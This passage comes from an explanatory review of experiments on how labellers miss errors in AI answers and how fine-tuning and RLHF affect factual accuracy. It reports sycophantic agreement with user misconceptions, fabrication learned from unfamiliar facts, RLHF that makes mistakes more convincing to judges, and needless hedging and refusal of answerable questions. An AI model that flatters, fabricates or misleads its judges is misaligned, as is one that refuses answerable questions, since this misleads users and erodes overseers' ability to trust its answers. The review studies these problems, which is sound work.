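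## Experiments on how well people judge factual answers

Researchers can count the errors people miss only if they know which answers are wrong. Four experiments from 2023 met this condition and involved text written by language models. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*) had crowdworkers mark errors in chatbot answers, then checked a sample themselves. Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (*Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*) asked programmers to judge ChatGPT's answers to coding questions. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*) had crowdworkers choose between an answer that corrected a user's mistake and one that convincingly agreed with it. Si, Goyal and colleagues (*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*) compared several kinds of help with checking a claim, including an explanation written by ChatGPT.

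| Experiment | Judges | Time | Sources allowed | Who decided what was correct | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosking and colleagues | Crowdworkers | Typically under 3 minutes per pair of answers | Wikipedia and Google | The researchers | Marked 4.3% of ordinary answers as false; the researchers marked 20.3% |
| Kabir and colleagues | 12 programmers | 20 minutes for about 5 questions | The web and code tools, but not Stack Overflow or ChatGPT | The researchers | Missed 39% of wrong answers |
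| Sharma and colleagues | 5 crowdworkers per pair | – | None | Lists of known misconceptions, plus some from GPT-4 | Chose the wrong answer more often on harder topics |
| Si and colleagues | 80 crowdworkers | No limit | Nothing, Wikipedia passages or AI explanations | A dataset based on Wikipedia | 41% of verdicts wrong with no help, 27% with passages, 26% with an explanation |

The error rates measure different things, so they don't show which group judged best. The models are also long out of date, but the experiments still give useful evidence about why people miss errors.

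### Confident wording

Hosking and colleagues tested whether an answer's tone affects how many factual errors people notice. They had five language models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Hidden instructions made some of the answers cautious and uncertain, and others authoritative and persuasive. Crowdworkers then said whether each answer contained a factual error. The researchers carefully checked 300 of the 1,500 answers themselves. These are the results after leaving out answers in which the model refused the request:

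| Tone of the answer | False according to crowdworkers | False according to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Ordinary | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Assertive answers were the most likely to contain errors by the researchers' count, but crowdworkers marked the fewest errors in them. The researchers suggest that the cautious answers contained fewer errors because they were shorter and made fewer claims.

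The researchers' rates are imprecise because they checked only about 60 answers in each style. They also knew what they were testing and acknowledge that their checks were not strictly unbiased. Even so, the gap for assertive answers is too large to be chance. Given the small sample, the true error rate could be as low as about 15%, but that is still far above 2.2%.

The crowdworkers' rates understate how often a single worker noticed an error, because the researchers combined several workers' verdicts by majority and counted a tie as half. If four people judge each answer, as in the first part of the study, and each spots an error with probability $d$, the combined verdict records a share

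$$R = 3d^2 - 2d^3$$

of the errors. Working backwards from the table, a single worker would have spotted about 55% of the errors in cautious answers, 30% in ordinary ones and 18% in assertive ones. This assumes that workers judged independently, that all errors in a given tone were equally easy to see, and that workers never marked a true answer as false. In the earlier worked example, the reward model learned to favour a fabrication when $d$ was below 37.5%. By this estimate, only the cautious answers would have been above that threshold.

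General impressions also affected judgements of fact. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed workers an answer that the same model had written to a different request. Workers should have marked these answers as irrelevant, but they also marked them as false more often, even though the instructions told them to judge facts regardless of the request. Similarly, workers may be less inclined to look for errors in an answer that impresses them.

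A separate group rated overall quality from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they liked. Refusals lowered the score most, and factual errors again had little effect. Assertiveness and quality scores had a correlation of 0.68, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. This doesn't prove that an assertive tone raised the scores, since better answers may also sound more confident.

### Convincing wrong answers

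The programmers in Kabir and colleagues' experiment could search the web, read documentation and run the code, which gave them better ways to check answers than most labellers have. For each question, they read one answer from ChatGPT and one from the programming forum Stack Overflow, without being told which was which. They still failed to identify 39% of the wrong answers. Because there were only 12 participants, the true figure could easily be ten or fifteen percentage points higher or lower.

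Seven of the 12 programmers said that ChatGPT's logical, comprehensive explanations had made them believe wrong answers. The group preferred ChatGPT's answer to the human one 35% of the time, and 77% of the ChatGPT answers they preferred were wrong. ChatGPT was wrong on five of the eight questions (62.5%), so the programmers showed no sign of favouring its correct answers.

Sharma and colleagues made their wrong answers as persuasive as they could. They collected 266 misconceptions and had a model write 4,096 answers agreeing with each one, then used a reward model to select the best. Crowdworkers compared this answer with one that corrected the mistake and explained why it was wrong. They usually preferred the correct answer, but did so less reliably for harder misconceptions, meaning those that Claude 2 had rated as more likely to be true. (The reward model behind Claude 2 chose the wrong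 answer for 45% of the hardest ones.)

These crowdworkers were judging someone else's mistake, which should have made them more willing to accept the correction. A user who holds the mistaken belief might choose differently. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) criticises sycophancy research for not evaluating how people perceive the answers.

Ordinary preference labels reflect a similar mixture of motives. Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's public dataset by 23 features, such as truthfulness, then estimated how each feature affected labellers' choices. Other things being equal, labellers favoured truthful answers, but they also favoured answers that matched the user's beliefs. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the strongest predictors, although no single feature changed an answer's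 chance of being preferred by more than about 6%. GPT-4 decided which answers were truthful, so its mistakes may have affected the estimate for truthfulness.

### Reading the evidence or an AI explanation

Si and colleagues tested whether people judge claims better with source passages or with an AI explanation. Each participant judged 20 claims, half of them true, from a dataset whose writers had tried to fool readers. One group saw only the claim. Three other groups also saw ten Wikipedia passages, an explanation ChatGPT wrote from those passages, or both. A fifth group saw two explanations, one arguing that the claim was true and the other that it was false.

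The table shows how often participants reached the right verdict. The third and fourth columns split the claims by whether ChatGPT's single explanation was right, and the same split applies to participants who never saw that explanation.

| Help | All claims | Explanation right | Explanation wrong | Minutes per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59% | 61% | 49% | – |
| Passages | 73% | 79% | 54% | 2.5 |
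| Explanation | 74% | 87% | 35% | 1.0 |
| Passages and explanation | – | 87% | 43% | 2.7 |
| Explanations for both sides | – | 73% | 56% | – |

People worked more than twice as fast with the explanation as with the passages, and were about as accurate overall. But when the explanation was wrong, they accepted its conclusion 65% of the time and would have done better by guessing. The 65% is a false positive rate, the share of wrong answers that judges accept as correct. Kabir and colleagues' 39% measures roughly the same thing.

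A labeller who reads an assistant's answer without looking anything up is in much the same position as someone who sees only the explanation, because the text being judged is also the main evidence. Showing people the passages as well helped a little, but the difference could have been chance, and they still accepted wrong explanations more than half the time. Showing explanations for both sides made people less likely to follow a wrong verdict, but also less likely to follow a right one.

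Whether an explanation helps on average depends on how accurate it is. If ChatGPT's explanations are right for a share $a$ of claims, and the rates in the table stay the same, explanations produce more correct verdicts than passages when

$$0.87a + 0.35(1-a) > 0.79a + 0.54(1-a),$$

which means that $a$ is above about 70%. ChatGPT was right 78% of the time in this experiment. At 95%, people would be right about 84% of the time with explanations and 78% with passages. A company that looked only at average accuracy would then choose explanations, although people might still accept most of the wrong ones.

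### Experts and non-experts

Hosking and colleagues made the "expert" annotations themselves. They were language researchers, not specialists in the topics they checked, such as how to make sloe gin. Their main advantage over the crowdworkers was that they checked more carefully. They probably also spent more time on each answer. The crowdworkers earned £0.60 per pair of answers, and the median worker earned over £13 an hour, so a typical pair took less than 2.8 minutes. In that time, the worker had to look for seven kinds of error in both answers and rate their quality. The gap between the two groups is therefore better evidence that careful checking helps than that specialist knowledge does.

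Kabir and colleagues tested more directly whether knowledge matters, by asking programmers how familiar they were with each topic. Familiarity was not significantly related to whether they missed a wrong answer, although half of the participants blamed their mistakes on a lack of expertise. With 12 people, the test could have detected only a large effect, so expertise may still matter.

*In Crowd Veritas* (2025), a thesis on fact-checking by non-expert crowdworkers, reports that their combined verdicts correlate well with those of expert fact-checkers, even though individual workers often disagree. But a majority vote helps only when most of the voters are right. If each of four workers independently has an 18% chance of spotting an error, combining their verdicts as Hosking and colleagues did would record only about 9% of the errors. If a single flag were enough to trigger a careful check,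 about 55% of the errors would get one, but checkers would also spend more time on false alarms.

Niwa and colleagues applied a rule of this kind to their professional annotators. If one annotator found evidence that settled a claim and the others found none, the researchers kept that annotator's verdict. They also gave two new annotators the deciding passages for 50 claims and asked them to recheck the claims. Both new verdicts matched the original for 94% of the claims. The annotators could all have misread the same passage, but the result suggests that finding the right passage is harder than understanding it, at least for claims about public affairs in Japan. Understanding the passage might be relatively harder for technical material, such as a paper on quantum chemistry.

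None of these experiments directly compares, say, doctors with laypeople judging the same medical answers under the same time limit, so it is hard to know how much accuracy a company gains by paying for experts instead of giving ordinary labellers more time.

### Tests of time limits

In Si and colleagues' experiment, the correlation between time and accuracy was only 0.099. Among people who saw only the explanation, it was −0.54, so those who took longer tended to do worse. People often take longer because a claim is difficult or because they are confused, and either could also lead to more mistakes, so the negative correlation does not mean that this group would have done better with less time.

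The relationship between time spent and accuracy can also vary between items. *Time-Sensitive Bayesian Information Aggregation for Crowdsourcing Systems* (2015) examined tasks in which workers matched names in a text to web pages. Workers who took longer did better on some names, worse on others, and about the same on the rest. For an ambiguous name such as "Southern Avenue", a worker might have to open the page to judge correctly. An average over easy and difficult items can hide the ones where extra time matters.

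To measure the effect of time limits, Maddalena, Basaldella and colleagues (2016), in *Crowdsourcing Relevance Assessments*, gave different limits to similar workers judging whether a document was relevant to a search topic. Limiting the time improved the workers' judgements, perhaps because a deadline helps people concentrate. They did best with 25 to 30 seconds, which is some evidence that more time is not always better.

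Workers can judge a document's relevance by reading it on the screen, but they have to look elsewhere to find out whether a study was invented. In *The Many Dimensions of Truthfulness* (2021), crowdworkers took an average of 85 seconds to rate how true a statement was, partly because they had to give a web address to justify the rating. With a limit of 30 seconds, most of them would probably have had to skip the search. Researchers who study fact-checking sometimes worry more about people being too quick. *Can the Crowd Judge Truthfulness?* (2021) required workers to spend at least 10 seconds on each judgement.

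Several experiments with AI answers have set a time limit, but none compared it with a longer one on the same task. Some use *QuALITY* (2021), a test with multiple-choice questions about long texts. Its makers checked the questions with readers who had no time limit and earned bonuses for accuracy. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), participants had five minutes for each of these questions. The researchers deliberately made this too short to read the text, so that participants would have to work with an unreliable AI assistant. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave judges three minutes for each reading question and ten for each program. Comparing these projects can't isolate the effect of time, because the people, the help they had and the answers they judged also differed.

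There seems to be no published experiment in which labellers judge the same assistant answers under different time limits, or in which researchers then train a model on each set of labels. The claim that short limits make assistants less accurate therefore depends on combining three separate findings: people miss many errors, checking often takes longer than labellers have, and models learn from the resulting labels. The argument is plausible, but it doesn't show how much accuracy a company would gain by raising a limit from 5 minutes to 15.

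The first of these experiments would be cheap. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in $d$ from 30% to 40%, researchers would need about 360 judgements of wrong answers under each time limit. At 5 and 15 minutes per judgement, the labelling would take 120 hours and cost about $1,900 at the $16 an hour that GlobalLogic paid its generalist raters. Adding an equal number of correct answers, so that labellers don't learn to expect errors, would double the cost. AI companies may well have run such tests without publishing them.

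### Which mistakes more time could fix

More time would probably have helped Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers, who could use Google but had less than three minutes for a typical pair. They might not have used the extra time, though, because they earned the same £0.60 however carefully they worked. Kabir and colleagues' programmers had a stronger reason to be thorough, since the researchers told them to value quality over the number of answers. They all used their full 20 minutes, which left about four minutes per question to read, test and rate two answers. They tended to miss errors they could find only by running code or reading long documentation, and more time could have helped them catch some of these.

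More time alone would have helped Sharma and colleagues' crowdworkers much less, since they had no internet access. Someone who has never heard that a popular health belief is a myth won't discover it by rereading the answer. These workers lacked knowledge, so they needed a search engine and time to use it.

Si and colleagues' participants had no time limit, but they made some mistakes that more reading could have prevented. The ten passages contained about 1,900 words, which take over seven minutes to read at 250 words a minute. Participants spent two and a half minutes, so they must have skimmed. When people with both the passages and a correct explanation still reached the wrong verdict, they had misinterpreted the evidence in 38% of cases and had to guess because the evidence was insufficient in another 29%. Slower reading might fix some of the misinterpretations, but for 18.5% of the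 claims, the passages lacked at least part of the evidence participants needed.

Confident wording can stop people from checking an answer at all. Participants in Si and colleagues' study spent about as long on claims with wrong explanations as on those with right ones, so the wrong explanations don't seem to have made them more suspicious. If a labeller trusts an answer, they may not use the extra time a longer deadline gives them.

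A simple calculation shows how these causes combine. Suppose that a labeller decides to check the false claim with probability $u$, finds the evidence within the time limit with probability $f$, and understands it with probability $k$. Then

$$d = u f k.$$

The following values are made up, except that the first row is set to match the estimate for assertive answers.

| Change | $u$ | $f$ | $k$ | Errors spotted ($d$) |
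|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 18% |
| More time | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 32% |
| More suspicion | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 36% |
| Both | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 65% |

In this example, neither change alone reaches the 37.5% threshold, but the two together easily pass it. A company that doubled its time limits without changing its instructions might see little benefit and wrongly conclude that time doesn't matter.

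Instructions may be an easy way to make labellers more suspicious. In an experiment by Hosking and colleagues, some workers checked for a list of specific errors before they rated overall quality. Their quality ratings followed the errors they had marked more closely than the ratings of people who had never seen the list did. This suggests that the errors they noticed had more influence on their ratings, but it doesn't show that they found more errors.

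### Newer models

Current assistants probably make fewer obvious mistakes than the ones in these experiments, which removes some of the clues participants relied on. In 41% of the cases where Si and colleagues' participants correctly rejected a wrong explanation, they did so because it contradicted itself. In one case, ChatGPT called a claim about a man's death and burial false, then gave details that confirmed it. A newer model that invents a study is less likely to contradict itself in this way.

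There is little comparable evidence on how often people miss factual errors in answers from 2025 and 2026 models. The closest recent experiments measure persuasion. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI model told to argue either for or against it. Across several leading models, arguing against the theory was not consistently more persuasive than arguing for it. People also rated the AI as more informative and more collaborative when it argued for the conspiracy, which is worrying if labellers reward the same qualities.

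In these experiments, arguing against a conspiracy theory produced more large changes in belief than arguing for it, and later corrections reversed the effect of the arguments in favour. The participants were also talking with models that the researchers had allowed to lie, rather than checking an answer for errors, so a labeller who expects mistakes should be harder to convince.

Labellers' objections also become less reliable as errors become rarer. Among the claims that Niwa and colleagues' annotators could settle, about one in five was false. If a labeller catches 40% of false claims and wrongly rejects 5% of true ones, then out of 1,000 claims, 200 of them false, the labeller rejects 80 false claims and 40 true ones, and two thirds of the rejections are right. If a newer model makes only 20 false claims in 1,000, the same labeller rejects 8 false claims and 49 true ones, and only 14%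 of the rejections are right. At three minutes each, a second person could recheck all 57 rejected claims in less than three hours and restore the true ones. Finding the 12 false claims that the labeller accepted would mean checking the other 943 claims, which would take about 47 hours.

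## What training on labellers' written answers does to accuracy

Labellers usually write more accurate answers when they have time to research them. But a model trained to imitate those answers may become less accurate, because it can learn to make factual claims that its earlier training gave it no basis for. This effect has appeared in several experiments since 2024, and its size depends heavily on how long the training lasts and how much of the material is new to the model.

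### Schulman's hypothesis

In a 2023 talk at UC Berkeley, John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who led a team working on ChatGPT, compared a pretrained model to a graph of connected facts, according to the technology news site The Decoder. In his comparison, supervised fine-tuning teaches the model how to use the graph.

Suppose a labeller writes that the genre of *Star Wars* is science fiction. The model already learned this in pretraining, so the answer trains it to report what it has learned. Another labeller correctly writes that the spin-off film about Han Solo was called *Solo*. If that title was missing from the pretraining data, the answer trains the model to give a title without having learned the right one. The second labeller usually can't tell what the model has learned.

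Goldberg (2023) developed the argument in writing in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, limiting it to questions that the model has to answer from its own knowledge. This excludes creative writing and tasks with a supplied text. When the model doesn't know the labeller's answer, training can have two effects. The model can memorise that one answer, which is harmless but not very useful. Or it can learn to give an answer of the right kind even when it doesn't know the correct one, which means making things up.

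The opposite mistake would teach the model to withhold answers it could give. In Goldberg's example, a model that learns to imitate the outputs of one of OpenAI's GPT models may learn to abstain on questions it could have answered, because the GPT model couldn't answer them. A labeller who writes "I don't know" out of their own ignorance could have the same effect.

One of Goldberg's readers objected that if training adjusts the whole network, the model might simply add the new fact to its knowledge. Another cited OpenAI's InstructGPT results, in which the model trained only on demonstrations hallucinated less than the original GPT-3. But OpenAI reported those hallucination rates for tasks with a supplied text, which Goldberg's argument doesn't cover. The first objection was harder to answer without an experiment.

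### Known and unknown facts

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues ran that experiment on PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model, in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024). They used short questions with a single correct answer, such as "Where is Paris located?"

1. They put each question to the pretrained model with ten different sets of worked examples. For each set, they recorded the model's most likely answer and 16 randomly sampled ones, which made 170 answers per question.
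2. They classed a fact as unknown if all 170 answers were wrong. It was "highly known" if the most likely answer was right every time, "maybe known" if it was right only sometimes, and "weakly known" if only sampled answers were ever right.
3. They built training sets of 6,142 questions each and varied the share of unknown facts.
4. They tested the trained models on questions about other people, places and works. Some models stopped training when they did best on a separate set of questions, after 5 to 10 passes through the data. Others continued for 50 passes, by which time they had learned every training answer.

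The models could not have learned the test answers during fine-tuning, so a lower score meant a model had become worse at using its pre-existing knowledge. Gekhman and colleagues counted this as hallucination, whether the model had lost the fact or still stored it but answered incorrectly.

The table shows results for training sets that contained only one type of fact, and for the natural mixture, in which 36% of facts were unknown.

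| Facts in the training set | All test questions, stopped early | All test questions, 50 passes | Highly known test questions, stopped early | Highly known test questions, 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.7% | 98.4% |
| Maybe known | 43.6% | 43.2% | 98.4% | 97.5% |
| Weakly known | 39.2% | 35.4% | 95.0% | 73.5% |
| Unknown | 37.5% | 25.8% | 95.6% | 55.8% |
| Natural mixture | 43.5% | 41.8% | 98.0% | 95.5% |

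After 50 training passes through facts it had not known, the model gave wrong answers to 44% of the questions it had reliably answered before fine-tuning, even though all of its training answers were correct.

The harm came from learning the unknown facts, not merely from their presence in the training set. The model learned them much more slowly than the known ones, so it had learned only a few by the early stopping point. Removing the unknown facts from the training set made almost no difference to accuracy when training stopped early, but a large difference after 50 passes.

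Gekhman and colleagues summarised the pattern with a formula. If the model has learned known facts making up a share $k$ of the training set, and unknown facts making up a share $u$, its accuracy in per cent is roughly

$$36.9 + 7.3k - 8.3u.$$

For a model that has learned the whole set, $k = 1 - u$, which gives $44.2 - 15.6u$. Raising the share of unknown facts from 5% to 10% would lower accuracy by about 0.8 percentage points, while raising it from 5% to 50% would lower it by seven. A few obscure facts in a large set of demonstrations should therefore reduce accuracy only slightly.

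The effect also spread to other kinds of question. For example, learning where unfamiliar places are could make the model worse at recalling who founded a company. The loss was smaller than on questions similar to those in training, but it fits Schulman's idea that the model picks up a general habit of answering without knowledge.

The model did best after training on "maybe known" facts rather than very familiar ones, apparently because this taught it to recall things it was unsure of. A company that told labellers to write only about famous people and events would lose this benefit.

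These results come from one model, which the researchers trained only on answers of a few words. A real assistant learns many tasks at once, and these may need different amounts of training, so a developer can't necessarily stop at the best point for all of them.

### How a model guesses

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, studied what a model says when it doesn't know the answer. They used Llama 2 7B, a model with seven billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). They propose that a model can lower its training penalty on an unfamiliar question without knowing the answer, by learning only what answers to such questions usually look like.

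The first test used multiple-choice questions. In one training set, the correct answers to unfamiliar questions were spread evenly over A, B, C and D. In another, half were B and half were C. On new unfamiliar questions, the model trained on the first set spread its answers over all four letters, while the model trained on the second answered mostly B or C. On familiar questions, both models favoured the right letter.

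The mathematics of training predicts this. As with the reward model, the average penalty is smallest when the predicted probabilities match the shares in the training data. On the second set's unfamiliar questions, splitting the probability evenly between B and C gives a penalty of 0.69, compared with 1.39 for splitting it evenly among all four letters. The model therefore lowers its penalty by learning the pattern, even though it has learned no facts. With written answers, the pattern might be that a question about a person's birthplace is answered with the name of a town.

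Kang and colleagues then trained three models on trivia questions. They trained the first on the correct answer to every question. It answered most familiar questions correctly and made up answers to the unfamiliar ones. They trained the second to answer "I don't know" to unfamiliar questions, and it learned to give that answer to new unfamiliar questions. They trained the third to answer "I don't know" equally often, but on randomly chosen questions, and it learned to abstain regardless of whether it could answer correctly.

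The third model illustrates a risk of having labellers admit their own ignorance. Their admissions would partly match the gaps in the AI's knowledge, since people and AI models both tend to be worse at answering questions about obscure subjects. But a labeller who knows no chemistry might write "I don't know" to a question that any large AI model can answer, and so train the AI not to answer it.

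When a model writes longer answers, it can make up many of the details. Kang and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on existing plot summaries, then asked it for the premise of *Sam and Friends*, a series of short films with puppets. The model wrongly said it was about a small, yellow, furry dog who lived with a boy named Jimmy. On average, only 45% of the claims in its plot summaries and 47% of those in its biographies were true.

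Reward models can have the same problem. A reward model trained on highly rated answers full of facts it can't verify may give high scores to other unfamiliar claims. Kang and colleagues trained one reward model on answers from GPT-3.5 and another on answers from Llama 2 7B itself, which were mostly wrong on unfamiliar questions and so had low scores. Reinforcement learning with the first reward model raised the share of true facts to 54% for plots and 53% for biographies. With the second, the share reached 80% for plots and 64% for biographies.

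### Answers written with better sources

Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *FLAME*, came closest to testing what happens when the writer of a demonstration has better sources. They had the pretrained Llama 2 7B write biographies of 500 people, with and without a system that retrieved relevant documents. Software split the biographies into claims and checked them. In a test on biographies of 183 people, 55.4% of the claims were correct with retrieval and 39.1% without it.

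The researchers trained one copy of the model on each set of 500 biographies and tested both copies without retrieval. The copy trained on the more accurate biographies was slightly less accurate, at 35.7% compared with 37.9%. Both made about 13 correct claims per biography, but the less accurate copy made 23.7 false claims and the other made 21.8. The gap is small enough that chance might explain some of it.

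The gap was much larger when Lin and colleagues also trained the model to prefer biographies written with retrieval over those written from memory. Accuracy fell to 23.5%, with nearly 35 false claims per biography. A company that rewards an assistant for resembling well-researched answers could therefore make the assistant less accurate, at least if it can't do the research itself.

Lin and colleagues also tested human demonstrations on the larger Llama 2 70B, using 3,200 instructions from Open Assistant, a public collection of crowdsourced conversations. They trained one model on the human answers and another on answers the pretrained model had written. A third was trained on the pretrained model's answers to factual requests and on human answers to everything else. "Alpaca Fact" and "FAVA" are two sets of varied factual requests.

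| Source of the training answers | True claims per biography | False claims per biography | Accuracy, biographies | Accuracy, Alpaca Fact | Accuracy, FAVA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning, five examples shown | 15.3 | 13.5 | 53.1% | – | – |
| Humans | 21.1 | 26.8 | 44.7% | 38.6% | 54.4% |
| The model | 19.6 | 20.6 | 48.5% | 42.0% | 53.3% |
| The model for factual requests, humans for the rest | 19.9 | 19.5 | 49.5% | 41.4% | 54.2% |

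Replacing the human answers to factual requests removed about seven false claims per biography and only one true claim, and the model followed instructions about as well as before. But accuracy did not improve on FAVA, so the benefit depends on the task.

This comparison can't isolate the effect of unfamiliar facts, because human answers also differ from a model's in length, style and level of detail. A model that learns to write longer biographies will probably make more mistakes even if every fact in its training data was familiar.

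### More research and more unfamiliar facts

If Schulman is right, giving labellers more time has a drawback as well as a benefit. Suppose a labeller has to explain who a minor nineteenth-century composer was. Writing quickly from memory, they might say that he was German and wrote piano music, which a large model has probably already learned. With an hour and a good library, they could add his teacher, his first publisher and the date of his last concert. The second answer is better for a reader, but it trains the model to state three more facts that it may not have learned beforehand.

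Rushing labellers doesn't solve this, because someone in a hurry may get a date wrong, and a false date is also unlikely to be something the model has already learned. Gekhman and colleagues trained only on correct answers, so their experiment can't show whether false ones do more damage. None of these studies varied how long human labellers worked or what they could consult. The retrieval system was a substitute for a labeller with better sources, and it may have chosen different facts than a person would have.

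### Later replications

More recent experiments have mostly supported Gekhman and colleagues' result. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026), the model's accuracy on facts held out of training reached 93% within one or two passes through the training data, then fell by about 15 percentage points as the model learned new facts. When the researchers trained the model without the new facts, accuracy stayed stable, so further training alone was not the cause.

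*How do language models learn facts?* (2025) reports a similar pattern. Fine-tuning a model on facts about new individuals quickly made it worse at recalling facts about those from pretraining, and it learned the new facts more slowly than it lost the old ones. Mixing old facts into the new training data only partly prevented the loss.

One possible mechanism is that the model overuses what it has just learned. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites a finding that learning a new fact makes a model more likely to produce the names in its answer, even in unrelated contexts. After learning that an obscure painter was born in Ghent, for instance, the model might give Ghent as the birthplace of other people.

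### Fitting the answers to the model

Developers can respond by fine-tuning a model only on facts the model learned in pretraining. According to Gekhman and colleagues, Meta did this for Llama 3 in 2024 by making sure its fine-tuning examples were consistent with that knowledge.

Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, published a detailed procedure of this kind. They applied it to 3,468 human-written answers from Open Assistant and to Qwen 3 4B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba:

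1. A stronger model splits each human answer into claims and writes five questions about every claim that requires factual knowledge.
2. The pretrained Qwen model answers each question twice.
3. A claim counts as known if at least two of the five questions get an answer that supports it, and no more than two get one that contradicts it.
4. The stronger model rewrites the human answer without the unknown claims. If too little remains, it writes a refusal instead.

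By this test, about a fifth of the factual claims in the human answers were outside Qwen's knowledge. That is more than one might expect in ordinary demonstrations, though a bigger model's knowledge would presumably cover more of the claims.

Becker and colleagues compared this procedure with three others and with the original human answers. They tested each trained model on biographies of 500 people and on WildHalu, a set of questions about 500 people, places and other subjects. The table's claims per biography are calculated from their totals and exclude refusals.

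| Training answers | Biographies refused | Supported claims per biography | Unsupported claims per biography | Claims supported, WildHalu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human, unchanged | 4 | 10.2 | 18.1 | 76.6% |
| The model's own, as in Lin and colleagues | 6 | 10.3 | 19.9 | 73.0% |
| The model's own, checked against Wikipedia | 6 | 7.4 | 10.1 | 80.1% |
| Human, without claims the model found improbable | 3 | 10.1 | 12.4 | 81.2% |
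| Human, without claims the model couldn't recall | 252 | 10.3 | 8.0 | 84.2% |

Training on the model's own answers had helped Llama 2 70B but did not help Qwen 3 4B. Qwen 3 4B is much smaller, so its answers probably contained more mistakes for it to imitate. Training did help when the answers were first checked against Wikipedia, which fits this explanation.

Removing the claims that the model couldn't recall worked best, but the model then refused to write half of the biographies. In nearly all of these cases, the model trained on unchanged answers had hallucinated about the person. Even so, the number of supported claims in the biographies fell from 5,061 to 2,561. On WildHalu, the model also refused some questions about well-known subjects.

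Gekhman and colleagues found a similar drawback when they kept the unknown questions but changed their answers to "I don't know". With half of the training questions relabelled, the model whose training was stopped early answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. Without relabelling, it answered everything and got 43% right. As a share of all test questions, wrong answers fell from 57% to 22%, but right answers also fell, from 43% to 36%. This trade-off is worthwhile for questions about drug doses but may not be for trivia.

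All of these methods discard some of what a careful labeller found out. A developer could keep that information by including the labeller's source in the training example, so that the model learns to take the fact from a text instead of recalling it. Google similarly trained LaMDA to search and revise its answers, and Goldberg considered imitation very effective for tasks with a supplied text. The model would then learn how to use a source from the labeller's extra research, but this would help only an assistant that can look things up.

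## What training on labellers' preferences does to accuracy

Training on preference labels can teach an assistant to avoid falsehoods that labellers recognise, but it can also make the assistant's remaining mistakes more convincing. OpenAI reported both gains and losses in accuracy for InstructGPT. In a later experiment, models won more approval from human judges without getting more answers right, although critics have since reported serious bugs in the experiment's code. Neither project compared labels made quickly with labels made slowly.

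### InstructGPT before and after RLHF

OpenAI measured accuracy after each stage of InstructGPT's training, which gives a rough idea of what demonstrations and preference labels each did. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), which announced the models, combined the results for models of different sizes:

| Model | Made-up information, tasks with a supplied text | TruthfulQA score |
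|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 41.4% | 22.4% |
| Trained on demonstrations only | 7.8% | 20.6% |
| InstructGPT (demonstrations, then RLHF) | 17.2% | 41.3% |

By OpenAI's figures, RLHF made hallucination more than twice as common as after supervised fine-tuning alone. The 21% quoted earlier comes from the research paper and makes the increase slightly larger. InstructGPT still made up information much less often than GPT-3, which is the comparison OpenAI emphasised. RLHF also doubled the TruthfulQA score, which supervised fine-tuning alone had not raised.

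Labellers probably recognise many of the popular myths in TruthfulQA, so they can reward answers that avoid them. A small invented detail in a summary is easier to miss, even with the original text on the screen, and it may make the summary look more useful. OpenAI also had labellers put helpfulness first when making the training data. These are plausible reasons for the mixed results, but OpenAI did not test them.

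The hallucination rates also depend on what labellers noticed. If RLHF made invented details harder to spot, labellers would have missed more of them in InstructGPT's answers, and the true gap between the two trained models would be larger than the table shows.

### The same labels with different training

OpenAI trained two versions of the model with RLHF. For one, which became InstructGPT, it mixed some of GPT-3's original pretraining text into the reinforcement learning because RLHF had lowered scores on tests such as translation and reading comprehension.

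*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* gives TruthfulQA results for both versions. In one test, the models simply answered the questions. In another, OpenAI told them to reply "I have no comment" when they were not certain. The table covers the largest models, which have 175 billion parameters.

| Model | True | True and informative | True, told it could abstain | True and informative, told it could abstain |
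|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 28.4% | 25.1% | 43.8% | 24.2% |
| Demonstrations only | 51.5% | 27.1% | 85.2% | 20.6% |
| RLHF without pretraining text | 75.5% | 75.2% | 94.4% | 58.8% |
| InstructGPT | 71.2% | 68.9% | 61.0% | 31.5% |

When the models could abstain, 39% of InstructGPT's answers were false, compared with 15% for the model trained only on demonstrations. But the demonstrations-only model had fewer false answers mostly because it was uninformative. The other RLHF model gave false answers about 6% of the time and was much more informative than either. So a detail of the training method greatly changed how well the model used the option to abstain, even though the preference labels came from the same project.

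Software scored these answers, and OpenAI acknowledged that the automatic scores overstated the gains from RLHF, so the very high scores for the version without pretraining text may be inflated. In OpenAI's human evaluations of TruthfulQA answers, the improvements over GPT-3 were small but statistically significant, though the smallest InstructGPT model did slightly worse than GPT-3 of the same size.

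Preference training also made InstructGPT hedge unnecessarily. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there was no way to predict the result accurately, then listed factors such as the cannonball's weight before mentioning that the pumpkin might be obliterated. OpenAI suspected that the hedging came partly from its instruction to labellers to reward "epistemic humility", or admitting the limits of one's knowledge. If so, the labellers had followed the instruction, but the reward model had learned to reward cautious wording even when the answer was obvious.

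### Higher approval without higher accuracy

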